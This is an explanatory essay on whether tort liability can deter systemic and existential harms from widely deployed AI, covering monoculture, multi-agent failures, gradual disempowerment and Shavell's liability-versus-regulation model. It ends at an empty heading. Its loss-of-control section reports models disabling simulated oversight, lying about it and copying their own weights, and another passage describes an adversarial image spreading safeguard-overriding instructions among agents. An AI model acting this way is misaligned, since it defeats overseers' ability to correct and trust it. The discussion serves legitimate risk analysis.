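# Systemic and existential risks from widely deployed AI, and whether civil liability can address them

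## What civil liability does and what makes a risk systemic

Civil liability is the body of law that requires someone who wrongfully or dangerously causes harm to pay the injured party. Lawyers in common-law countries such as the United States and Britain call it tort law. In a tort case, a private person or firm (the plaintiff) sues another (the defendant) in a civil court after the harm, usually for money. In criminal law, by contrast, the state prosecutes and punishes, and in regulation, a legislature or an agency sets rules before harm occurs. American judges have made most tort rules case by case, and each of the 50 states has its own version, which its legislature can change by statute.

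Tort law matters for artificial intelligence because a large part of the world uses the products of a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A serious fault in one of their models could hurt many people at once, perhaps in a way that nobody foresaw and that no single victim could sue over. Can the prospect of paying damages make these companies careful enough about harm on that scale, including harm from which humanity would never recover? If not, what should lawmakers change or add?

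### What a plaintiff must prove

Take an ordinary accident. A bakery has skipped two years of servicing on its delivery van. The brakes fail at a red light, and the van hits a cyclist and breaks her leg. Her hospital bills and lost wages come to $40,000.

A plaintiff suing for negligence has to establish duty, breach, causation and damage. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, found this four-part account in every American state, with perhaps two exceptions. They were criticising a draft of the Restatement, the American Law Institute's influential summary of tort law, which left duty out of its basic formula. The plaintiff bears the burden of proof for all four parts, according to *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, a teaching outline from Lewis & Clark Law School.

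The duty to take care is seldom disputed after a road accident. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, though duties concerning reputation or emotional distress are narrower. The duty does not depend on a contract, so a bakery owes it to cyclists its vans might hit, even if they have never bought anything from the bakery.

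Breach is a failure to act as a reasonably careful person would in the same situation, and the jury usually decides whether it happened. VCU's *Negligence Torts*, a university textbook chapter, explains that someone who does professional work has to act as a reasonable professional would. Courts also treat a departure from an industry's usual safety practice as strong evidence of negligence, so the bakery's defense is weaker if other firms service their vans every year.

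Causation has two requirements. First, the neglected brakes must have made the difference. If the cyclist had swerved in front of the van too late for good brakes to help, she would lose her case, however careless the bakery had been. Second, the connection between the neglect and the injury must be close enough for the law to hold the bakery responsible, which lawyers call proximate cause. In an example from LibreTexts' *Negligence*, an online textbook, a driver injures a pedestrian, another driver with neglected brakes crashes into her ambulance, and she dies of the injuries from that crash. Whether the first driver is liable for her death is a question of proximate cause.

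In negligence law, damage means the injury itself. If a bakery's carelessness causes its van to skid and the van narrowly misses a cyclist, she has nothing to sue for, even though the bakery was just as careless as if the van had hit her. Negligence law generally compensates people for harm, not for being exposed to a risk.

### Changing one fact at a time

If the bakery had serviced the van on schedule and a brake line had burst without warning, the cyclist would have the same broken leg, but her negligence claim would fail because the bakery had taken reasonable care. She would bear the cost of the injury herself.

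If the cyclist were instead hit by rubble from a demolition firm's blasting, the firm would have to pay even if it had taken every sensible precaution, because courts class blasting as an abnormally dangerous activity. This is strict liability, meaning liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. In the magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, adds the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand. When courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, they consider how large the danger is, how far reasonable care would reduce it, how much the activity is worth to society and how common it is. They seldom add new activities to this class. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, they also typically refuse to hold a manufacturer strictly liable on this ground once it has sold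 the dangerous object.

The cyclist may also be able to sue the manufacturer of the burst brake line. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, and how strict it is depends on the kind of defect. If one brake line in ten thousand left the factory cracked, she does not have to prove that anyone at the factory was careless. American courts adopted that rule partly because an injured person can hardly reconstruct what happened during production. If every brake line of that type contains a rubber that breaks down in hot weather, her claim is about the design. Many courts then weigh the dangers of the design against the cost of a safer one, which comes close to asking whether the manufacturer was negligent.

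It is unclear how much of this applies to AI models, because courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on the question, and the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object. One of them, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, reports in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that no state court has yet clearly resolved the question. On his reading, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

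In the example of the worn-out brakes, the $40,000 and a sum for the cyclist's pain are compensatory damages, which make good her loss. If a mechanic had warned the owner in writing that the brakes could fail any day, and the owner had kept the van on the road to save the repair bill, the jury could add punitive damages, which serve to punish or deter. Carelessness alone does not justify them. The Restatement's standard, which Ramakrishnan quotes, is outrageous conduct, shown by an evil motive or by "reckless indifference to the rights of others". He thinks a developer might well meet that standard if it released a model knowing there was a highly significant risk of the behavior that later caused the harm.

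### How the threat of damages deters

Having to compensate victims gives a company a reason to prevent harm. Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing $100 million in harm, for which its maker would have to pay in full. The maker's expected loss is 0.01 × $100 million, or $1 million, so it will spend up to $1 million to remove the risk. A partial precaution can also be worth buying. For example, a $500,000 safeguard that cuts the chance to 0.2% lowers the expected loss by $800,000, to $200,000.

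No official has to know that the safeguard exists or order the company to install it. Van der Merwe and colleagues see this as an advantage in a fast-moving field, where regulators are likely to know much less than the companies they oversee.

Strict liability and negligence both give the company a reason to buy the safeguard, but they differ on the remaining 0.2%. Under strict liability, the company still bears the expected $200,000 loss and has to decide whether the product is worth it. Under negligence, if a jury accepts that reasonable care required only that safeguard, the company owes nothing and the victims bear the remaining losses. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles add to the risk to pedestrians, yet few if any judges would let a jury find the detour negligent. A driver who had to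 pay for every accident regardless of fault would take the longer route only when the view was worth more to him than the added danger to others.

The $1 million figure also depends on assumptions that can fail. If only half of the victims ever sue, the expected loss falls by half. If the company wrongly puts the chance at 0.1%, it will stop spending at $100,000, and van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies most confident in their models, however irrationally, will be the most eager to release them. A company with only $10 million to lose would stop at $100,000 even with a correct estimate, because it is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay all the damages a court could award, and the part it can't pay doesn't deter it.

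### One victim, many victims and a shared system

Tort law fits the cyclist's accident well, and many of the early suits over general-purpose AI resemble it. In one suit that Ramakrishnan discusses, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him and that the company rushed it to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps to make it safe. The two sides are arguing about breach, much as the cyclist and the bakery would.

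Other accidents could cause separate losses to thousands or millions of people. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who, while testing a model, prompt it to create a computer worm. The worm escapes through a weakness in the test environment and damages millions of machines worldwide. Each owner has a measurable loss, but a $200 loss does not justify a lawsuit, and the owners live under different laws. After large-scale harm, a developer may also face costly suits in many jurisdictions at once, each with potentially different rules, and the total cost could bankrupt it, according to a 2024 primer from the research organisation RAND, whose key findings barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024) reproduces.

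If the worm stopped the network that a country's banks use to settle payments for a week, shops would lose sales and employers could not pay wages. People who own no infected machine and have never heard of the developer would run short of money. Because the harm is to a system everyone relies on, adding up individual claims would miss much of it. Election interference is even harder to fit into a claim for damages because, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe, such harm does not translate easily into physical injury or property damage.

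The European Union's AI Act, which sets duties for companies but does not itself award damages, makes comparable distinctions. The definition of a "serious incident" in *Article 3*, published online by the European Commission, includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A separate definition covers breaches of EU law that harm the "collective interests of individuals" in several member states.

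### Systemic risk and existential risk

In its general sense, a systemic risk is a risk of harm that spreads through society because many people and institutions depend on the same or connected systems, as when a payment network fails. The AI Act's narrower definition covers only risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from the developer to the firms that build on its model and their customers.

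Under this wording, an older, unremarkable model that ran in every hospital in Europe would fall outside the definition, although its failure could reach all of them on the same day. A future harm that nobody could reasonably foresee qualifies only on the basis of the models' reach. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible legal category, and so writes the uncertainty into law instead of resolving it. The term has an even looser meaning outside the Act. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses "systemic risks to humanity" for both an AI system escaping human control and the theft of a system by people who use it to speed up work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

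Scenarios like these may also be existential risks, a term that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity. He called a risk endurable if its victims could recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it would kill them or cripple them irreversibly. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom counts a major worldwide recession, and even a world war with conventional weapons, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. *Extinction of the human species*, a review that works from a similar definition Bostrom gave in 2013, also counts as existential a collapse that leaves survivors but no prospect of recovery.

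"Systemic" describes how a harm spreads, and "existential" describes how severe it is and whether anyone can recover from it. A week without bank payments would be a systemic harm that humanity would easily survive. A comet strike that killed everyone would be existential even if no shared system had failed. An event could be both if a failure spread through systems everyone relies on and nobody could undo the damage.

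The difference between systemic and existential risks matters greatly for liability because it acts after the harm. After a payments failure, a country still has courts, and a judgment against the company responsible can lead other companies to take more care. Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work for existential risks because there is no opportunity to learn from the error, and liability relies largely on trial and error. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to pay, so any influence damages have on that risk must come beforehand.

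## How widely deployed AI could cause worldwide harm

The argument that AI products could cause worldwide harm starts from the fact that many people rely on the same few models. Copies of a model are identical, so they all share any fault. Many copies also act inside systems that depend on one another, such as markets, software and power supply, where one failure can cause the next. The more work people hand over to AI, the harder it becomes for them to step in and fix problems.

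For widely deployed AI to pose a systemic or existential risk, the harm must be serious, it must push many people in the same direction, and something must stop them from correcting it. Wide use alone is not enough, since a spelling mistake in a word processor with a billion users would be worldwide but leave hardly anyone worse off. Five routes could meet these conditions: a flaw that all users of a model share, unplanned interaction among AI agents, failure or attack that spreads through infrastructure, a slow loss of human influence, and a sudden loss of control over a capable system. The evidence is good for some steps on these routes and thin for others.

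### A few models, hundreds of millions of users

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. More than half of the population uses AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, compared with less than a tenth in many poorer countries. In the United States, reported use ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Americans nonetheless adopted AI faster than they had adopted the personal computer or the internet. A country where few people use chatbots could still be harmed if its banks or suppliers depended on an AI model abroad.

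Few companies supply leading AI systems because developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) therefore expect many AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, to run on a small number of similar models. The EU's AI Act treats a model's reach as a factor in systemic risk. According to *Catastrophic Liability*, officials presume that a model has market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

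Even a small risk per conversation can injure many people when an AI is widely used. If each of 700 million users had one conversation a week, and one conversation in a million led to a serious injury, 700 people would be seriously injured every week. Those would still be separate accidents, like the cyclist's, and each victim could in principle sue. Cases in which many people are harmed together are harder to address.

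### The same flaw in every copy

Suppose that a thousand hospitals use AI models to check drug doses, and that any given model has a 1% chance each year of developing a dangerous fault. If every hospital uses a different model, about ten have a fault in a typical year, and neighbouring hospitals can take their patients. If all thousand use the same model, the average is still ten hospitals a year, but about one year in 100 they all have the fault together, and there is nowhere left to send the patients.

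Researchers call this kind of dependence algorithmic monoculture, which Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off when everyone adopts it, because independent evaluators, even less precise ones, make different mistakes.

Buying from different companies would help hospitals avoid shared errors only if the companies' models err differently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the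 figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed, which suggests that models may be growing more alike as they improve.

Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the probabilities that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave for 568 yes-or-no questions. The errors of any two models correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Overlapping training data may explain part of this. But even forecasters who work separately can make correlated errors, because their forecasts are judged against the same outcome. If one gives rain a 70% chance and the other 80%, and it stays dry, both errors are large and in the same direction. Some of the answers may also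 have been in the models' training data.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the problem that nobody can call models too alike without first deciding how alike they should be. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their successes were independent, both would be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so their results would match on 58%. Now suppose half of the questions are so easy that both models always succeed, and the other half are so hard that each model succeeds 40% of the time, independently. Each model still scores 70%, but their results match on 76%, even though there is no connection between the models. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking at which wrong answer the models chose, but a question can have one wrong answer that tempts everyone, including people.

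Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés to study the effects of shared errors outside an exam. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest for the same job. With 20 firms ranking people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Firms that judged well would also agree about the weakest applicants, so some of those rejections are not mistakes. Peng and Garg, whose theory the simulation tests, argue that monoculture can help applicants on average because those who receive offers have more power to choose.

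These results are far from showing that a thousand hospitals would fail together, because pharmacists, other software and local routines can catch a model's wrong answer before it harms a patient. Those checks do not protect patients if they run on similar models or if staff stop using them. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that reliance on AI encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny.

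### Agents that react to one another

Agents can also do harm together when none is faulty on its own. Hammond and colleagues describe how agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete, such as rival sellers, can collude. Things can go wrong especially fast in a feedback loop, where each agent reacts to what the others do.

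The best-known case is the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. *Financial Black Swans Driven by Ultrafast Machine Ecology* attributes the crash to a spontaneous mix of human and machine interactions that took five minutes. Later studies, which Hammond and colleagues cite, concluded that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. Machines helped turn a disturbance into a crash faster than people could react. A brief halt in trading helped to end it, and prices recovered most of the loss the same day.

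Errors can also build up as agents pass information along. In a small experiment with 100 news articles, Hammond and colleagues used GPT-4 to write ten factual questions about each article. They had an older model, GPT-3.5, rewrite the articles repeatedly in different styles, such as humorous or for teenagers, and answer the questions from each new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining accuracy, a drop that a check of any single rewrite could easily miss. Both models are now old, and newer ones may lose less.

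Hammond and colleagues wrote when groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare, and they knew of no chaotic dynamics among frontier systems. They expect more instability as the number of fast-acting agents grows. Monoculture is a related concern. If a few models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents, many of those agents may buy or sell at the same moment.

### Failure and attack through infrastructure

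Failures can spread far through power grids, payment networks and cloud computing. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, divides this process into stages. First, a small disturbance, such as a software bug in one model, spreads to other systems that depend on that model. Their failures then overload or mislead further systems. Past some threshold, the whole network changes abruptly.

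A fault in widely shared software can cause widespread harm even without AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. AI would add another shared component to such networks. How much damage a fault in it could do depends on what Bengio and colleagues call the deployment environment: how critical the surrounding system is, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. For example, a faulty model that only drafts emails for a power company could do far less damage than one with permission to switch off transmission lines, which could black out a region.

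An attacker could also start the failure deliberately. In one competition that used real software, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities. According to Bengio and colleagues, criminals and state-associated groups already use AI in their operations, but it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

Attackers can also target AI agents. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and others on a network of up to a million agents. A doctored image given to one agent could spread through the agents' routine contact, carrying instructions that override their safeguards. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If each affected agent passed the image to one new agent per round, for instance, the number affected would double every round and pass a million after 20 rounds.

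There is little direct evidence for this route. Hammond and colleagues list power blackouts and ecosystem collapses as network failures, but these did not involve AI, and in 2025 they still described agents in energy management and transport as a near-future development. The risk therefore depends largely on how many operators let models act on critical equipment, and on whether they can still run that equipment without the models. One advantage of uniformity is that a developer that hosts its own model can repair every copy at once. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall such a model after its release.

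### A slow loss of influence

People could also lose out to AI systems that do exactly what their owners want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a customer's coffee because they earn money by doing so, and she can buy it because someone pays her for her own work. In the United States, pay for labor has stayed near 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Governments need people's taxes and cooperation, including the cooperation of soldiers, who can refuse an order.

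If machines could do nearly all the work people do, better and more cheaply, firms that kept people on would lose business to firms that did not, and states that relied on human officials and soldiers would fall behind their rivals. Workers would no longer receive most of the income, so companies would have less reason to make what people want, and governments less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income, as evidence that rulers become less responsive to citizens when they depend less on their taxes.

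The institutions that usually restrain one another might weaken together. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would keep their spending power but depend on a state that no longer needed them. This could happen through a series of choices by firms and governments that each seemed sensible at the time, without any AI plotting it.

Little of this has happened so far. Bengio and colleagues report studies from the United States and Denmark that found no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and overall employment, while several others found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Labor's share of output also stayed stable through electrification and the spread of computers, which counts against the argument. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic,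 and people moved on to more complex work, but AI might also do the work people would move to. Economists disagree about whether it will.

### A sudden loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This could begin, for example, when a system learns a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended. In an experiment Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. The agent's behavior looked correct during training, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

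In a game, such an error does no harm. A far more capable system might resist correction, because staying switched on and gathering resources would help it reach almost any goal. Kasirzadeh recounts Bostrom's thought experiment of a superintelligent machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, which might kill people to stop them from switching it off.

An AI system could escape human control only if it had the ability, tended to use it, and worked in an environment that gave it the opportunity. Laboratory studies have found parts of this behavior. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had told it were its own code and parameters.

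On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control, because agents lost track of long tasks and models that misbehaved typically failed in basic ways or revealed what they were doing. That judgment may soon be out of date. The length of task that agents could complete had doubled every seven months on average since 2019, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents under test took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the evaluation organisation METR reported that August. Expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control ranges from implausible to likely enough to matter, according to a summary by ASIS International, a security industry association.

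Of the five routes, this one depends least on wide use. According to an analysis cited in *Catastrophic Liability*, developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up their own research, with less and less human oversight and out of regulators' sight. A system could escape control at this stage, before any customer had access to it. Wide deployment would still matter if the system could then act through millions of connected agents and automated services.

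### Why such harms are hard to predict

Kolt's law article *Algorithmic Black Swans* takes its title from the common name for rare events with extreme consequences. Experience is a poor guide to such events, as the hospital example shows. With a thousand separate programs, an observer would see about a hundred faults in ten years and could estimate the risk well. With one shared model, the chance of seeing no fault in ten years is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. An observer who saw no fault would probably conclude that the model was safe.

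Testing before release cannot fully make up for this lack of experience. Bengio and colleagues find that test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from actual use. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers also tend to test systems one at a time. Such tests miss problems that appear only when systems interact, such as a feedback loop among traders. Testing can also miss a threshold, because a network may absorb 99 small disturbances and collapse at the hundredth, even if that one is no larger than the others.

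Developers may also have little reason to look for these dangers. Kolt argues that they have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards because they do not bear the cost of harm that spreads thinly across society, and that market forces seem unlikely to solve the problem. Kolt proposes five principles of "algorithmic preparedness" for regulators and cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a warning, since governments could have prepared for a pandemic even though nobody could have predicted when one would come.

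### When a systemic harm becomes existential

The routes above end in an existential catastrophe only if humanity can never recover, and that requires further premises.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses about existential risk from AI. Under the decisive hypothesis, the risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically a superintelligent system acting against humanity. Such a system would need the ability to defeat everyone who tries to stop it, and goals that lead it to do so. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes "unrecoverable collapse". She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually.

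Her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated content has made rational public debate almost impossible, hijacked household devices attack power grids, and mass surveillance has changed how people behave in public. Humanity could survive any one of these. For the combination to be existential, damage has to build up faster than people repair it, and the crises have to worsen one another instead of prompting reform. The collapse also has to reach every region, because a surviving society could help the others rebuild.

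Kulveit and colleagues argue from different premises. AI has to replace people in nearly all the roles for which economies and states need them, since people who remained indispensable in some roles would keep some bargaining power. Those who hold back from replacing people have to lose out to competitors. People's loss of power also has to be irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would be, because a state with automated security forces could prevent the strikes, protests and revolutions through which people have forced change in the past.

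In relative disempowerment, the milder version, people may stay rich while losing the power to steer society. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and raw materials. Absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction. Whether relative disempowerment is an existential risk depends on how much humanity loses if it lives comfortably but no longer decides its future. The paper that draws this distinction describes that as an enormous loss of human potential, though someone who cares mainly about welfare might disagree.

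*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both works, points out that gradual accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a scenario of mounting breakdown. Frontier AI depends on chip factories, data centers and reliable electricity, and a society whose grids and markets kept failing would struggle to supply them. A breakdown might halt the technology before the damage became permanent, though the harm would still be terrible. The assumption fits relative disempowerment better, because the economy keeps growing in that scenario.

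### Does wide use make an existential catastrophe more likely?

The best-known sceptical account is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting organisations to change how they work are separate steps, and the last is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric power because their owners first had to reorganise production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to have time to find faults and write rules before they depend on AI for anything vital. They also expect much human work to consist of supervising AI.

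The claim of slow diffusion can be consistent with a technology having 700 million weekly users, because people can use a chatbot every week without depending on it. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that early users spent only a small share of their working hours with generative AI, and the low figures for American construction and agriculture fit their view. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition speeds up the later steps. A firm whose rivals let AI make decisions quickly has a reason to do the same before its managers have learned to supervise the system.

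Sceptics also expect people to adapt, as they have to earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing the problem will be enough, because the institutions that would have to fix it are under the same pressures. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use their wealth to influence law and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Many governments did eventually restrict smoking, which supports the sceptics, but those governments still needed the votes and taxes of the people smoking harmed.

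Using a variety of models is another possible protection. *Monoculture Robust Learning* reviews earlier research which found that many tasks allow many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so a varied supply is technically possible. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that the market provides less variety than the number of brands implies. Still, when two models both answered a question wrong, their answers differed about 40% of the time, so comparing them, though a weak check, would have revealed that at least one was wrong.

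Wide use could also reduce the danger, because millions of users find faults that a laboratory misses, and people who have lived through small failures may prepare for larger ones. This works best for faults that appear early, before they do much harm. It offers less protection against a fault that appears in every copy on the same day, or against a loss of human influence that looks like prosperity while it happens.

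Some routes to worldwide harm depend on wide deployment more than others. Gradual disempowerment requires very wide use of AI, so slow adoption would delay it and might prevent it. A developer with hardly any customers could lose control of an AI system inside its own laboratory, so the pace at which hospitals or building firms adopt AI has little effect on that risk.

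## The view that safety rules must come before lawsuits

Some scholars want governments to set safety rules before a developer releases a powerful model, and to keep lawsuits in a supporting role. They accept that the prospect of paying damages makes companies more careful. But they think this deterrent works least well for the worst harms, whereas a rule can require a precaution even if nobody would ever sue. The reasoning goes back to at least the 1980s, when Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when a society should control accidents through lawsuits and when through rules.

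### Shavell's four tests

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits with safety rules on four points: whether the authorities or the companies know more about the risk, whether the companies could pay for all the harm, how likely victims are to sue, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that societies had mostly chosen sensibly in using lawsuits for ordinary accidents like the cyclist's and direct rules for major hazards to health or the environment.

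Shavell had set out part of the reasoning mathematically a year earlier, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In the model, a company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. Society does best when x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. A company that faces only lawsuits instead minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that victims sue, y is what the company owns, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets.

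Suppose $1 million of care leaves a 1% chance of an accident, and each doubling of spending halves that chance. If the accident would do $10 billion of harm, spending $10 million on care minimizes the total cost to society. The chance of an accident is then 0.1%, so the expected harm is $10 million and the total is $20 million. Spending half or twice as much would raise the total to $25 million. But a developer that has only $1.8 billion in assets, and expects victims to sue only half the time, will act as if the harm were $900 million. It will spend $3 million on care, which raises the total to about $36 million.

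The regulator in Shavell's model can compel care without waiting for a suit, but it doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so it has to set one standard for all. If half of the developers could do $10 billion of harm and the other half only $100 million, the best single standard requires each to spend about $7.1 million on precautions. The safer companies then spend seven times what their risk justifies, and the dangerous ones still spend too little. Even so, precautions and expected harm for one company of each kind total about $28 million, compared with $38 million if society relied on lawsuits alone.

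In this example, lawsuits add nothing to the rule because they would lead even the dangerous companies to spend only $3 million. They would help a great deal if every developer owned more than $10 billion and victims sued 80% of the time. The dangerous companies would then spend about $8.9 million to avoid damages, the regulator could lower the standard to the $1 million that suits the safer companies, and the total would fall to about $22 million. Shavell therefore finds that combining rules and lawsuits is generally best, but that rules alone do just as well when the threat of damages is weak enough.

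### Applying the tests to AI

For the worst harms, developers seem unlikely to be sued or to be able to pay. No developer could pay for a pandemic that its model helped someone start. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. Many victims would also never sue. If a thief uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login, she may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which company made it.

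Lawsuits usually cost less to administer than regulation, because courts have work to do only after someone is hurt, while an agency costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Stationing an inspector in every bakery, for example, would be too expensive. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and according to Ramakrishnan they are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars, so supervising them would be cheap by comparison. Suing them is expensive, because a jury would need experts to explain how a developer trained and tested its model. Ramakrishnan points out that many of those experts used to work for the developers and may still hold shares in them.

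The small number of AI developers also weakens Shavell's main argument against rules, which is that a regulator wastes money because it can't tell many different companies apart. An agency that oversaw five or six developers could study each one and set requirements to match.

The remaining test, knowledge, gives the best argument for lawsuits. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to use that knowledge. Lawsuits help less when the company doesn't understand the risk either. Shavell extended his model to cases where the regulator knows something about the risk that companies do not, and showed that a standard can then correct for companies underestimating it. For example, a government's weapons scientists may understand better than a software firm which laboratory instructions are dangerous.

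Damages also do little to fund AI safety research. When one developer discovers how to make models safer, its rivals can use the discovery too, so each has a reason to leave the expense to the others. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI favours making liability the centrepiece of AI governance, but concedes that liability alone is not an effective tool for such public-good problems.

Shavell's tests favour liability, however, for the kind of harm at issue in the suits now in court. The parents of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot know which company to sue, and that company can pay.

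### Slow courts and overconfident companies

Van der Merwe and colleagues add two arguments that Shavell's tests don't capture. One is that courts make law slowly. A claim can take years or even decades to reach final judgment, and the great majority of viable claims settle first, so judges get few chances to say what care a developer owes. In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the first major suits over a chatbot. In January 2026, according to a news report that Ramakrishnan cites, the defendants agreed to settle it and four related cases, so no jury decided whether the company had been careless.

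AI could change so much during a lawsuit that the judgment would concern a product nobody used any more. If the length of task that AI agents can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 380-fold during a five-year lawsuit.

Slow litigation weakens the law's guidance to companies more than its deterrent effect, though. Van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of long litigation can make companies careful, and that a jury can fault a developer for omitting a precaution that no regulator had thought to require.

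The other argument is that liability may not stop developers who underestimate the danger. In an auction for an oil field, the bidder who most overestimates the oil tends to win, and then loses money. Economists call this the winner's curse, and something similar could happen with AI. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, each with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and each would earn $8 million from a release. The expected harm from each release is $10 million, so none of them should release. But the companies can only guess at the danger. If their guesses are 0.3%, 0.6%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%, the two most optimistic companies will go ahead, even if the law would make them pay for all the harm.

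An overconfident company that causes a small accident pays for it and may learn from it, but after a catastrophe it is too late to learn. Competition makes this worse because one company's haste can weaken its rivals' reasons to be careful. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore want every company that develops a sufficiently powerful model to take certain precautions, whatever it thinks of the risk.

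### Ramakrishnan's change of view

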